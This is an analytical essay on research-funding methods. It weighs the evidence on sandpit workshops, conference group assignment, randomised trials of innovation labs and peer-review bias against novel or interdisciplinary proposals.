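RCSA moved Scialog online during the pandemic. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), by Zajdela, Abrams and three current or former RCSA staff, compares five virtual Scialog conferences with four in-person ones, covering more than 12,000 pairs of participants. It also uses data on over 250,000 pairs of speakers at three large physics conferences.

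Time in assigned groups helped people team up both online and in person. According to the paper, assigned groups had a significantly larger effect online, while informal contact mattered more in person. In RCSA's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?*, Zajdela describes the effect of assigned groups as similar in the two settings, so the difference may not be very large. A simple explanation for it is that people online do not run into each other at meals, and RCSA's attempt at a virtual happy hour had mixed success.

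In RCSA's article, Zajdela says online conferences were about half as effective as in-person ones at helping people get to know the wider group. A smaller share of online participants also submitted a proposal (80%, compared with 88% in person).

In Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money* (2022), Zajdela calls the switch to online conferences "a rare natural experiment", but the format was not all that changed. RCSA also cut the online conferences from three days to two and gave participants an extra week to write their proposals. People attending from home during the pandemic were also tired and distracted, so a virtual sandpit today might go better.

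Hybrid events, with some people in the room and others on screen, look less promising. At a 2024 conference on microbial ecology, described in *MEEhubs2024*, virtual participants reported fewer formal scientific discussions than those who attended in person, and some felt they had a second-class experience. RCSA avoids fully hybrid conferences because it doubts it can keep people on an equal footing. However, Bennett and Xiao (2026), in *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design*, describe a hybrid conference of more than 200 people at which over ten teams formed, though the count doesn't show how many would have formed anyway.

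### New teams or different teams

Unlike the Harvard experiment, the Scialog studies did not use randomly assigned groups. The 2,500 alternative schedules deal with much of this problem, but the organisers chose the final schedule by their own criteria. If they chose it because it grouped people who looked like promising partners, some of the ninefold difference would be a selection effect. Three of the 2022 paper's six authors also worked for RCSA, which has an interest in showing that its conferences work. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but a replication by outsiders at another funder's events would be valuable.

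A bigger difficulty is that almost everyone at a Scialog conference joins a team. Two people who met in a small group and teamed up might each have joined someone else if the algorithm had separated them. The ninefold difference therefore shows that organisers can influence who works with whom, but not that small groups increase the number of teams. Multiplying it by the 300 pairs at a sandpit would not give a reliable estimate of how many teams the event will add.

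*Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial at the University of Florida. The team matched similar communities of researchers, chose one from each match at random, and paid two people in it who had not recently worked together to collaborate. Comparing whole communities let the team see whether a new partnership added to the total number of partnerships or replaced another.

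Most of the partnerships that form at a sandpit are probably new, although no such trial has confirmed this. Boudreau and colleagues calculate that any two members of Harvard Medical School's faculty have a 0.06% chance of publishing together in a given year. At that rate, an average of 0.18 pairs out of 300 would publish together each year. Sandpit participants share an interest in the topic, so their rate might be several times higher, but it would still be low. Without the sandpit, each participant would more likely have worked on a project with an existing colleague than on the same project with the same stranger.

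A funder that counts new teams as a success is assuming that they will do better research than the old ones. Boudreau and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between reviewers' scores for applications from same-room pairs and for the others. At the Scialog conferences, neither contact nor prior acquaintance had a significant effect on which proposals RCSA funded, though with only 25 funded proposals across the four conferences, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

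### Arranging the groups

An organiser who wants new teams should rely on groups of three or four, especially early in the week. If 24 participants split into six groups of four, each person meets three others per round, so everyone needs at least eight rounds to meet all 23. Eight half-hour rounds take four hours, which fits easily into the first two days of a sandpit. Larger discussions are useful for sharing information, but they give each pair much less time to talk.

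The case for repeated contact is weaker than the memory model makes it look. RCSA's algorithm is designed to avoid putting the same people together, so the Scialog data contain few examples of pairs who met repeatedly. It still seems sensible to let participants choose whom to see again once they have met everyone, because an algorithm cannot detect which conversations went well. Funding visits after the event is probably worthwhile too. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* reports that collaboration rose by about 50% among scientists newly connected by cheaper flights.

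Mixing fields at random is unlikely to be enough, because sharing a room had no effect on Harvard pairs from different clinical areas. People from different fields need some other common ground, such as a problem both want to solve with different methods. They also need more time than people from the same field, so the organiser should put them together on Monday or Tuesday rather than leave them to find each other the night before the pitches. RCSA now tells participants in advance who will be in their small groups, so they can look up one another's work. Nobody has tested whether this helps, but it costs almost nothing.

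If some people cannot travel, the organiser should hold some days entirely online for everyone instead of having a few people join by video. In-person days are best spent getting acquainted, which works least well at online conferences, and online days are best spent developing projects. Online sessions need assigned small groups throughout, because there will be few chance conversations to make up for a poor schedule.

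An organiser with several equally good schedules should also choose one at random. This takes no extra time and would remove the main doubt about whether the groups affected who teamed up.

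## Whether projects from sandpits turn out better

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of projects from the sandpits in Britain, the United States, Norway or Austria with open-call projects that had similar topics and budgets. The obvious way to find out whether a sandpit's new teams do better research is to compare the two groups' novelty, citations and later funding, and whether their teams stay together.

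EPSRC could probably have compared sandpit projects with open-call projects by now. In October 2012, Collins, Kearney and Maddison searched its online grants database for the word "sandpit" and got 363 hits (*The Ideas Lab Concept, Assembling the Tree of Life, and AVAToL*, 2013). EPSRC has also compared its funding methods before. *Citations belie claims that pure research is best*, in Times Higher Education, reports a citation analysis that found no significant difference between research funded through EPSRC's open call and research it directed towards particular topics. But the articles analysed came from final reports that EPSRC received in 2003–05, and Collins and colleagues date the first sandpit to December 2003, so few if any sandpit projects could have finished in time to be included.

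The available evidence consists of a randomised trial, a blind comparison of a different kind of scheme, a long list of outcomes with no comparison group, and the impressions of participants and organisers.

### A randomised trial of week-long labs

Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, tested two five-day "Innovation Labs", another name for sandpits, on early-career medical researchers in the United States. The first lab, in November 2017, addressed opioid misuse, and the second, in April 2018, addressed helping people maintain a healthier lifestyle. The team screened 107 applicants for relevant expertise and suitability for the format, and 95 entered the trial. For each lab, the team divided participants into two groups with a similar mix of disciplines, degrees, ages, sexes and ethnicities, and randomly chose which group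 would attend. The other group carried on as usual at their own institutions.

Everyone in the trial had applied and passed the same screening, which removes the selection effect that undermines most other evidence on sandpits. The randomisation was somewhat weak, though, because a single draw each year decided which group attended. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how evenly the team had divided people into groups beforehand.

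Those who attended reported submitting more grant proposals over the following year than the control group did. This is the trial's only encouraging result, and it could be due to missing answers. Forty people did not say how many proposals they had submitted, and Hawk and colleagues counted them as having submitted none. People who had enjoyed a week at a lab may have been more willing to fill in its questionnaires. If everyone in both groups had submitted three proposals, but only 70% of the lab group and 45% of the control group had answered the question, the recorded averages would have been 2.1 and 1.35, despite there being no real difference. These response rates are invented, but they would leave about 40 answers missing, as in the trial.

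The trial also can't show whether the proposals were connected to the lab, because many participants skipped the part of the questionnaire that asked for collaborators' names.

As a more objective measure, the team counted how many different co-authors each person had in PubMed in the 18 months before and after the lab. The number grew by about the same amount in both groups. If Hawk and colleagues had followed only the people who attended, they might have credited the lab with that growth. Early-career researchers gain co-authors anyway, so a before-and-after study of a sandpit is very weak evidence of its effect unless it has a control group.

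The null result is also limited because the count ended 21 months after the lab, when a team that met there might still have been collecting data. One or two new co-authors would also be hard to detect among a medical researcher's other new co-authors. The study's questionnaires on attitudes to collaboration were even less informative, because people who apply to spend a week collaborating with strangers already like collaborating, and both groups scored near the maximum from the start.

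The trial also offered far less money than a funder with £3 million could. Teams could apply for up to $3,000 after the 2017 lab and $4,000 after the 2018 one. The trial therefore tested whether the week itself changes what researchers do next, which is much harder to achieve than getting good projects out of a workshop with large grants attached. It did not compare the labs with an open call. One of the five authors works for Knowinnovation, which ran the labs and sells similar ones, but this is less worrying because the main results are so unflattering to the labs.

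### A blind comparison of a different scheme

The closest anyone has come to judging the research itself, without knowing how it was funded, involves a scheme that was not a sandpit. In 2012 the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds British social science, began a pilot offering up to £250,000 for ambitious, high-risk projects. Times Higher Education's *ESRC proposes a whole new way of thinking* (2012) reported that the council's chief executive, Paul Boyle, was "not quite sure" that enough transformative work was coming through. Applicants wrote two anonymous pages, then presented their ideas to the reviewers and other applicants.

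The *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme* (2016), by the consultancy Technopolis, included two experiments with a panel of senior academics. The panel compared successful applications with unsuccessful ones, and then research outputs from the scheme with outputs from ESRC's standard grants, without knowing which was which. Technopolis calls the evaluation's findings "impressive", so the scheme presumably did well, but its summary gives no scores to show how large any advantage was.

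Hiding which programme each paper came from stops panel members from praising a paper because it came from one for transformative research, but it doesn't correct for differences in who applied. ESRC had asked for people who wanted to challenge established assumptions, and they might have done equally original work on a standard grant.

Even a large advantage for the ESRC scheme would be weak evidence about sandpits, because its applicants had their ideas before they met anyone and did not have to find partners among strangers. Their two-page proposals were also anonymous, whereas sandpit mentors spend a week with the people they judge. If the scheme produced more original work, the likely reasons are the applicants it attracted, the short anonymous form, the chance to explain an idea in person and reviewers who knew they were looking for risk. A funder could add all of these to an open call.

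UKRI's *Review of peer review* (2023), which Technopolis also carried out, reports that the ESRC applicants were generally supportive of one another's pitches, even though they were competitors. This finding does carry over to sandpits, where participants comment on rival projects all week, because it shows that rivals don't necessarily disparage each other's work.

NSF's INSPIRE programme for high-risk research, which was not a sandpit either, has had a similar evaluation. *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire* asked experts to rate brief summaries of its projects and of matched projects from other NSF programmes. Rating summaries avoids waiting years for papers and citations. It would also suit sandpits, because it measures how original the plans were.

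### Fifteen years of the Keck Futures Initiative

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, ran the Keck Futures Initiative for 15 years with $40 million from the W. M. Keck Foundation. Its main activity was a series of three-day conferences on themes that crossed science, engineering and medicine, such as synthetic biology. Participants worked on questions in small assigned groups, with members of the organising committee as mentors. Nobody competed for money at the conference, but participants could apply afterwards for seed grants to pursue their ideas.

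The National Academies' *Fifteen Years of Innovation and Impact* gives the totals.

| | Total | Per seed grant |
|---|---|---|
| Seed grants | 202 | |
| Money awarded | $14.6 million | $72,000 |
| Later funding from other sources | $158 million | $782,000 |
| Publications | 205 | 1.0 |
| Citations | 6,442 | 32 |
| Patents | 6 | 0.03 |

The later funding is nearly 11 times the value of the seed grants and about four times the programme's full cost of $40 million, which included the conferences and prizes in science communication. The participants might have raised this money without the conferences, because the organisers had set out to find the best talent, and such people attract funding anyway. One ordinary research grant could account for $782,000.

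Later funding is an awkward measure of success for high-risk research. Funders create these programmes because they think ordinary panels avoid risk. If they are right, the riskiest projects will have the most trouble winning money from those panels later, and a programme that backed only safe projects would look more successful.

The National Academies also describe individual cases, and one of them shows how hard it is to tell what the programme caused. John Cumbers, who had won a seed grant, organised a workshop on what synthetic biology could do for NASA and then founded a company that runs conferences for the industry. He thought he was probably heading that way already, but that the grant gave him prestige, which helped him attract famous speakers. So the programme seems to have sped up his work, but it would be wrong to count the whole company as its result.

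The National Academies' *Collaborations of Consequence* (2018) reports that within three months of a conference, nearly 75% of participants had some contact with a person they had not previously known. Exchanging emails counted as contact, a standard that any conference could easily meet, especially one that pays all its participants' costs.

Still, separating the conference from the grants gave people time to find out whether an idea was any good before they asked for money, and they did not have to impress their mentors by the end of the week. But a group with no prospect of money that week has less reason to settle on a plan, and busy people may forget about the idea once they get home.

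### What participants said about a lab on the origin of life

In September 2016, 29 scientists spent a week at a hotel in Maryland devising research on how life began. NASA and NSF ran this Ideas Lab together and eventually awarded $8.9 million to five projects. About a year and a half to two years after the workshop, Freeland gathered attendees' recollections for *Assessment of the 2016 Origins IdeasLab*.

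The recollections are mostly enthusiastic. Funding officers described some of the proposals as radically new, and a participant said the group had come up with projects that none of its members would have thought of alone. The facilitators doubted that normal review would have funded the ideas. But only nine of the 29 scientists gave feedback, and those who disliked the week may have been less inclined to give any. Freeland had also held the NSF grant that paid for the scientists to attend, and an extension of it paid for the assessment.

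The most informative evidence comes from a proposal that was not ready in time for the lab's own funding round and went through a traditional review instead. According to one of the organisers, the reviewers criticised it for taking chances and proposing a bold new paradigm, which the lab had encouraged. This is a single case, reported by someone who believed in the lab. It suggests that the lab's judges and an ordinary panel had different standards, but it doesn't show which of them was right about the proposal.

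The list of awards names 21 investigators on the five projects. Eight of them were on more than one project, an overlap that none of the interviews mention. All eight were among the nine investigators on a project about translation, the process by which cells build proteins. Two people were on three projects each. Because the five projects shared so many people, they were unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Some participants told Freeland that colleagues had joined several proposals in case one of them failed. That is sensible for a scientist, but it gives the funder a less varied set of projects.

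### What organisers claim

Collins and colleagues report that many of NSF's programme officers "feel" that Ideas Labs have produced risky, potentially transformative ideas that the standard process might not have generated or funded. Their view deserves some weight because they read ordinary proposals all year. But they had chosen to run the labs, and one of the article's three authors worked at NSF. The article also says that, in EPSRC's experience, sandpits give markedly different results from the usual grants process, which may well be true but doesn't show that the results are better.

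UKRI's 2023 review reports no comparison between sandpit projects and ordinary grants, although it gives sandpits and other matching events four stars for strength of evidence, its highest rating. That rating is supposed to mean several credible sources that include experiments or other measurement. The findings it describes are that research communities have formed, participants have become more open to creativity and more people can do multidisciplinary work. One of the eight works it lists is an article whose main argument is that sandpits often fall short of their potential.

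Four stars might be defensible for the claim that these events help people from different fields work together, but that rating is far too high for the claim that the resulting research is better. Reports on shorter events also tend to lack evidence of this, although *Science Speed Dating to Spur Inter-Institutional Collaborative Research* acknowledges that its organisers had no control group.

### A funding rule that emerged late

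The critical article is by Maxwell, Benneworth and Siefkes, who had experience of sandpits themselves and interviewed people involved in a 2014 sandpit in Norway, called an Idélab. The Research Council of Norway paid for the projects through three of its subject areas, nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, so every project had to involve at least two of them.

The Norwegian version of the call explained this rule, but the English version did not, and the organisers played it down before the event and during its first few days. Participants spent those days imagining projects without regard to disciplinary boundaries, then discovered that the boundaries still applied and that the social sciences and humanities could have only a minor part. One of the researchers said that at another Idélab they would be "less open-minded, and more targeted towards what the funders actually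 want".

The rule was reasonable, since a nanotechnology budget should fund some nanotechnology, but participants were told about it too late. People who learn on Wednesday that half their ideas were never eligible have wasted two days, and they will spend the start of the next sandpit trying to guess the unstated rule.

Maxwell and colleagues saw something similar in Austria. A call for a sandpit on intelligent machines stressed interdisciplinary work and the human side of the subject, but the funding agency would pay only for applied research that might lead to a product. They also argue that funders often expect proposals to be more developed than strangers can manage in a few days. This rewards participants who arrive with a project already in mind.

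Interviews like these are good evidence of how a sandpit can produce conventional research even when its participants are adventurous, but they cannot show how common the problem is or whether it made the Norwegian projects worse. The Research Council of Norway accepted the criticism and tried to do better at later Idélabs. Another funder can easily avoid the problem by putting every binding restriction in every language version of the call and repeating the restrictions on Monday morning.

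### Why inventing in a group can help or hurt

Psychologists have often compared brainstorming groups with the same number of people who work alone and then pool their ideas. The people working alone usually produce more ideas, even after the experimenters remove duplicates. This is in large part because only one group member can talk at a time. In an hour's discussion, four people have an average of 15 minutes each to speak, but four people writing alone have an hour each. Group members also forget ideas while they wait, keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, or leave the effort to someone else.

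Groups whose members first write down ideas alone, then meet to compare, criticise and combine them, tend to do better than groups that talk throughout. Members can still build on each other's ideas, but the first confident speaker has less influence on what everyone thinks about.

These experiments have mostly used simple problems that everyone in the room understands about equally well, whereas participants in a sandpit know different things. If a project needs to combine a geologist's knowledge with a biochemist's, neither is likely to think of it alone, however long they have. Collins and colleagues point out that outsiders can also ask useful naive questions, or may know that their own field has already solved a similar problem. A group may also be better at rejecting ideas than at producing them. One of the funding officers at the origin-of-life lab thought much of the creativity lay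 in choosing which ideas to keep.

Sandpits should include time for both thinking alone and group discussion. Half an hour of silent writing before each discussion would take little time, and the four-day break in the middle of UKRI's metascience sandpit gave participants a longer chance to think alone.

After a sandpit produces an idea, a team of people new to each other has to carry it out. Studies of published papers have associated teams of first-time collaborators with more original work, which is encouraging for sandpits. But these studies include only teams that published, so they may overstate how well new teams do. New teams may also know little about what each member can contribute. Teams at the origin-of-life lab formed around ideas, and Freeland heard that access to equipment and graduate students, which they had hardly discussed, became very important when they wrote their proposals.

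### How sandpits fail

A sandpit can fail without anyone noticing, because participants often enjoy the week and the funder always gets fundable projects. The organiser has to look for more specific signs of whether it worked.

| Failure | Signs |
|---|---|
| Teams settle too early | Few people change groups after the second day; final projects resemble what members wrote in their applications |
| Reinvention | A team cannot name the closest existing work or say how its project differs |
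| Dominant voices | The same few people present every idea; the person who proposed a project is no longer on its team |
| Pleasing the assessors | A project changes after every mentor's comment; people join several teams as insurance |
| Abandonment | A team has no date for its next meeting; members drop out before the full proposal |

Workshop participants can settle on a group or project too early. The Keck conferences originally encouraged people to stay in their assigned groups to the end, but after complaints the National Academies let them regroup around new ideas halfway through. The facilitators of the labs in the randomised trial went further and urged participants to keep moving between projects for the first three days.

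Some people at the origin-of-life lab told Freeland that participants did not know enough about the history of the field, or about work that other grants were already supporting. Outsiders can get excited about an idea that specialists tried 20 years ago. This is more likely at a sandpit because participants are freer from received opinion, which is also what makes sandpits attractive. Every team should therefore have to search the literature before its final pitch.

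**Dominant voices.** A woman at the same lab said that two men had constantly talked over her. Another participant had been dropped from a team by the time it wrote its proposal, and established or forceful researchers took over some projects towards the end. Conversely, senior people who had joined too many teams pushed less experienced colleagues into leading projects they did not feel ready for. The funding officers deliberately kept their distance from the teams, so they had to rely on the mentors to tell them if someone was being dominated. It would be safer to ask every participant privately, each evening, whether anyone is shutting them out.

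One scientist told Freeland that the best way to get funded was to follow the mentors' feedback even if you disagreed with it. That is hard to avoid when the people giving advice also judge the result. It was worse at this lab because the mentors became a formal review panel in the middle of the week. None of them had clearly understood beforehand that this would happen, so they could not have warned participants how to treat their advice. The National Academies told the Keck mentors to resist steering groups towards their own disciplines, an instruction worth copying. An organiser can also ask each team which piece of advice it rejected and why, since a team with no answer has probably been too obedient.

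The origin-of-life lab took place in September 2016, but the NSF projects did not start until July 2017. Participants complained that the momentum had been allowed to fade and that nobody had told the whole group which projects had won. The delay was particularly hard on scientists at small institutions, who could not move a graduate student from teaching to research at short notice. Small, immediate grants like those in the Hawk and colleagues trial would help keep teams together. Six grants of $4,000 would cost $24,000.

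Some projects should be abandoned, though. If a team spends three months testing a risky idea and finds that it cannot work, stopping is the right decision and the funder has learned something. But an outsider can't distinguish this from a team whose members went back to their old jobs without learning anything about the idea for the funder. The funder should therefore ask every team six months later what it tried and why it stopped.

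## What open calls lose when panels judge unfamiliar ideas

A sandpit is easier to justify if open calls reject good ideas for being unfamiliar. Many researchers are convinced that they do, and several studies have found that panels give less money to unconventional researchers. Showing that the panels are wrong to do so is much harder, and the best-known experiment on the question is less conclusive than its abstract suggests.

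### Where an unusual idea can get lost

In a typical panel review, researchers decide whether to apply, and the funder's staff send each application to a few experts, who score it separately. Staff average the scores, and a committee discusses and ranks the applications. The funder then funds projects from the top of the list down until the money runs out. Suppose one potential applicant wants to develop a mathematical theory of which goals an AI system will pick up in training.

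If this researcher expects a panel to dislike the theory, they may propose a safer experiment or decide not to spend weeks writing an application. Rejection also discourages people from trying again. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) cites an older estimate that 33% to 48% of natural scientists who faced an initial rejection stopped working on that line of research, though some of those lines were presumably not worth pursuing.

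If the researcher does apply, a lot depends on who reviews the proposal. A mathematician might find the mathematics routine, and a machine-learning engineer might object to the lack of experiments. Both criticisms could be fair, but neither reviewer would have judged whether the theory helps predict how an AI system will behave. *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common problem for interdisciplinary applications, though it calls some of the evidence anecdotal.

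Averaging can also hide strong support. If three reviewers give the theory 10 out of 10 and two give it 4, it averages 7.6 and ranks below a proposal that all five rate 8. A funder who wants one outstanding result might prefer the proposal that three experts consider exceptional.

A committee can rescue such a proposal if someone argues for it, but discussion can also hurt it. Jacqueline Lane, Misha Teplitskiy and others ran experiments with 369 reviewers across two grant competitions at a US university. They showed reviewers other people's scores and let them revise their own. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. If committees behave the same way, a critic will tend to lower a proposal's score more than an enthusiast will raise it. But an advocate arguing in person may be more persuasive than a high score alone.

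### An experiment with 2,130 scores

The medical school that received 150 short proposals on one disease area also used them for an experiment on reviewers. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* describes how 142 of the school's faculty members each scored 15 proposals for likely impact on a scale from 1 to 10. The reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

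In the experiment, the organisers assigned proposals to reviewers at random, so any proposal could go to a specialist or an outsider. This meant they could measure how a reviewer's own expertise affects scores. Funders normally send proposals to people who know the subject, so a harsh score from a specialist might reflect either the specialist or the kind of proposal that specialists receive.

Reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own specialty. The researchers measured this closeness by comparing the keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's own papers. The most distant reviewers scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest ones did (95% interval about 0.2 to 1.5), after adjusting for each proposal's general quality and each reviewer's general generosity. All the reviewers were medical researchers, so even the most distant were not very far from the proposal's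 field.

Harsher scoring by specialists may not hurt unusual proposals. Few people are close to an idea that nobody has worked on, so its reviewers will tend to be outsiders, who score more generously. The effect is a bigger concern for a funder when several fields compete for the same money, because a field with plenty of available specialists will get lower scores than a field with few.

The paper's explanation is that specialists notice more flaws. Rivalry looks less likely, because scores rose steadily as reviewers' expertise got further from the proposal's topic, instead of dropping sharply among reviewers who worked on nearly the same problem. But nobody knows how good the proposals were, so the experiment can't show whether the specialists were right. Ranking the 150 proposals by the closest reviewer's score alone, instead of the average of about 14 scores, moved them by 32 places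 on average. That is less than the 50-place average difference between two unrelated rankings, and some movement is expected anyway because a single person's score is bound to be erratic.

Closeness can also work in an applicant's favour. The paper discusses Danielle Li's study of committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Applicants who cited committee members' work were more likely to win. However, the committees' decisions on those applicants agreed better with a citation-based measure of quality, so the members may have been both biased and better informed. Unlike the medical school's reviewers, the NIH members knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together.

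### How solid the novelty penalty is

The medical-school experiment is also a common source for the claim that reviewers dislike novelty. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* estimates that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than an otherwise similar proposal with the least novelty. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

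In the 2012 working paper, the penalty for an increase of one standard deviation in novelty was 4.5 percentile points in the ranking, or about seven places out of 150. The published version does not include that figure.

Researchers can't assign novelty to proposals at random, so they have to adjust for everything else that differs between them. The estimated penalty depends heavily on these adjustments. Without them, it is 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with no penalty.

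The researchers had the necessary data for only some applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores. With about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover roughly 49 proposals. All reviewers of a proposal were judging the same degree of novelty, so the estimate rests on about 49 cases.

The adjustments include terms for individual keywords. With about 12 keywords per proposal, there could easily be more keywords than proposals. If so, the regression has very little information left to estimate the effect of novelty, and the estimate may depend on which keywords the researchers included. The adjustments explain nearly as much of the variation in scores as a separate term for every proposal would. The paper presents this as reassuring, but it could just as easily mean that there are almost as many adjustments as proposals.

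The experiment is therefore good evidence that specialists score more harshly, but weak evidence that reviewers penalise novelty. Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about conventional ones. This result may be more useful to a funder, because it means that looking for proposals with the widest spread of scores probably won't identify the bold ideas.

### How much reviewers disagree

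Reviewers in the experiment disagreed a great deal about all the proposals. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences in reviewers' generosity explained 19%. The rest came from particular reviewers liking or disliking particular proposals, or from chance.

If differences between proposals explain a share r of the variation in single scores, and reviewers judge independently, then by a standard formula those differences explain n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r) of the variation in the average of n scores. With r at 0.26, this share is 51% for three reviewers, 64% for five and 83% for 14. So with three reviewers, about half the variation in average scores comes from who reviewed each proposal.

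Other funders have had similar trouble. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 1981 study of NSF in which scores varied more among reviewers of the same proposal than from one proposal to another. They also cite an analysis of more than 2,000 Australian applications, very few of which scored clearly above or below the funding line.

This kind of disagreement hurts ordinary ideas as well as unusual ones. The funder can reduce it by recruiting more reviewers, or accept it and draw lots among proposals near the funding cutoff. But extra reviewers don't correct a prejudice they all share. If all 14 reviewers underrate a new approach, their average score will be too low, however precise it is.

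### Who loses out in established schemes

Three studies of real funders have examined whether unconventional researchers win grants less often. But they measured unconventionality by the researchers' careers and teams, not by the ideas in their applications.

*Key success drivers in public research grants* (Banal-Estanol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) examined 18,576 applications to EPSRC from 1996 to 2007 that involved engineers at 40 major British universities. About 34% were funded. The study looked at features it associated with "radical" research, such as new collaborations, members trained at other universities, and a mixture of basic and applied researchers. All three lowered the chance of funding. A lead researcher with a doctorate from another university was 3.1 percentage points less likely to win than one who worked where they had trained. Interdisciplinary researchers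 did no better or worse than others.

Prestige mattered more than these features. Belonging to the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, raised the chance of winning by 5.3 percentage points. That is more than twice the gain from every team member publishing ten more papers a year in journals with an impact factor of one.

Banal-Estanol and colleagues also checked what the winners produced. They could trace a paper from 2008–10 to only 383 of 1,493 projects funded in 2005–07. Teams with more members trained elsewhere were more likely to have such a paper, which suggests that the panels had underrated them. But new teams were less likely to have one, so the panels may have had good reason to doubt them. This weakens the case for sandpits, which exist to create new teams. However, publishing one paper within a few years is a modest test, and it favors quick, safe projects.

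The Swiss National Science Foundation's SINERGIA scheme was meant for breakthroughs by teams of established scientists. In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) studied 255 applications to the scheme from 2008 to 2012. They counted scientists as novel if a recent paper of theirs was the first to cite two particular journals together and at least 20 later papers cited the same pair. The second condition was meant to exclude combinations that later research didn't take up.

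Applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale. They were also 31 percentage points less likely to win, after adjustment for publication records, the amount requested and other factors. The paper's percentages imply that novel scientists led only about 35 of the applications, of which about ten (29%) won, compared with 47% of the rest. The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain with so few cases. Teams with a small minority of novel scientists did no worse than teams with none, so panels may accept a novel scientist when most of the team is conventional.

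Despite the poor results, scientists with novel past papers were about 15% more likely to apply than colleagues with otherwise similar records. This is some evidence against self-censorship, at least when a scheme asks for breakthroughs. But Ayoubi and colleagues measured novelty by past papers, and these scientists may well have submitted cautious proposals.

The European Research Council was created in 2007 to fund risky, pioneering research. According to *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win its grants than those without one, even among people with excellent publications. The penalty was greatest for early-career researchers and for those outside the top institutions.

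The European study also measured what applicants published after the decision. Early-career winners published more highly novel work than the unsuccessful applicants they were compared with, but partly because the unsuccessful applicants had cut back on it. Those applicants may have concluded that novel work isn't rewarded. If so, a panel can make a field more conventional by discouraging novel work among the people it rejects. The cutback also means that a simple comparison of winners with losers would overstate how much the grants increased novel work.

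Two funders with an explicit interest in breakthroughs favoured applicants with more conventional records, so asking for risky work is evidently not enough to make panels choose it. Still, none of the three studies could show what the rejected projects would have achieved.

### When the panel is right

Panels may score unusual proposals lower because those proposals are weaker on average. Some combinations of ideas are new only because everyone who considered them saw that they would not work. Counting previously unused pairs of keywords can't distinguish these from the good ones. Boudreau and colleagues cite Lee Fleming's patent research, which found that new combinations of components did worse on average but varied more and produced breakthroughs. They also concede in the published version of their medical-school experiment that novel proposals may have had lower expected value.

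Reviewers sometimes reward novelty too. Misha Teplitskiy and others examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. Editors accepted the most novel fifth at a rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. But journal reviewers judge finished work and can see whether an unusual idea produced anything, while grant reviewers have to predict whether it will.

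Even good reviewers will choose the wrong projects if the funder asks them the wrong question. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of a result worth 5 and another has a 5% chance of a result worth 100. A reviewer asked whether each plan is likely to work will correctly favor the first, even though its expected value is 3 and the second's is 5.

The funder could ask reviewers for separate estimates of an idea's chance of success and its value if it succeeds, then multiply them. Reviewers' estimates of small probabilities will be crude, because hardly anyone can distinguish a 2% chance from a 5% one. But the funder could at least tell whether a reviewer thinks an idea is worthless or just unlikely to work.

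*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* suggests coaching reviewers about their own limits and giving them a measure of each proposal's novelty. The coaching seems worth trying. The novelty measure is riskier because the available measures agree poorly with one another, and reviewers may give a number on the form more weight than it deserves.

### A call built for unusual combinations

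A funder can also redesign the whole process. Each of UKRI's research councils covers a group of disciplines, and projects that fall between councils can be hard to fund. From 2023, UKRI tested a £65 million open call for such projects, each costing between £200,000 and £1.2 million.

UKRI recruited about 300 assessors to judge the applications instead of using outside reviewers. It chose them from more than 1,300 candidates for their experience of interdisciplinary work and trained them to judge it. Researchers first submitted a short outline. If UKRI invited a full application, three assessors compared notes online and sent the applicant one agreed set of comments and questions. A panel then discussed the application and the applicant's reply before settling on a score. In the first round, UKRI drew lots among some of the highly rated applications.

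This process addresses several ways an unusual idea can get lost. A strange idea takes less work to propose in a short outline. Agreeing on the questions prevents three specialists from sending contradictory demands, and the reply lets applicants correct misunderstandings, as they can at a sandpit. Applicants and assessors both liked this exchange.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to universities' internal selection | Not required | 1,060 |
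| Outlines submitted | 979 | 576 |
| Full applications invited | 175 | 100 |
| Projects funded | 36 | 32 |
| Share of outlines funded | 3.7% | 5.6% |

The second round looks less competitive only because UKRI limited how many outlines each university could submit. Only 3.0% of everyone who entered the universities' internal competitions went on to win funding. The limits saved UKRI's assessors a lot of reading, but they left the first rejections to universities that might not know how to judge unusual work. Some assessors thought the second round's ideas were safer as a result, while others saw more potential for groundbreaking results. UKRI found that the limits had no major effect on the mix of applications.

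Davé and colleagues conclude that panel discussion made assessment fairer and more robust. Part of their evidence is that the panels' agreed scores were more spread out than the averages of the three assessors' initial scores. But averaging narrows the spread of scores, because high and low scores cancel out. A wider spread makes it easier to separate winners from losers, but it doesn't make the selection more accurate.

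Observers also disagreed about whether experts dominated the discussions. One team saw the member who knew most about a topic sway the outcome in a couple of panels, but another team, watching other panels, saw little sign of this. Assessors with experience in both the sciences and the humanities or social sciences gave lower scores than those from only one side, perhaps because people who have done interdisciplinary work are harder to impress with promises of it. Specialists at the medical school were similarly harsh.

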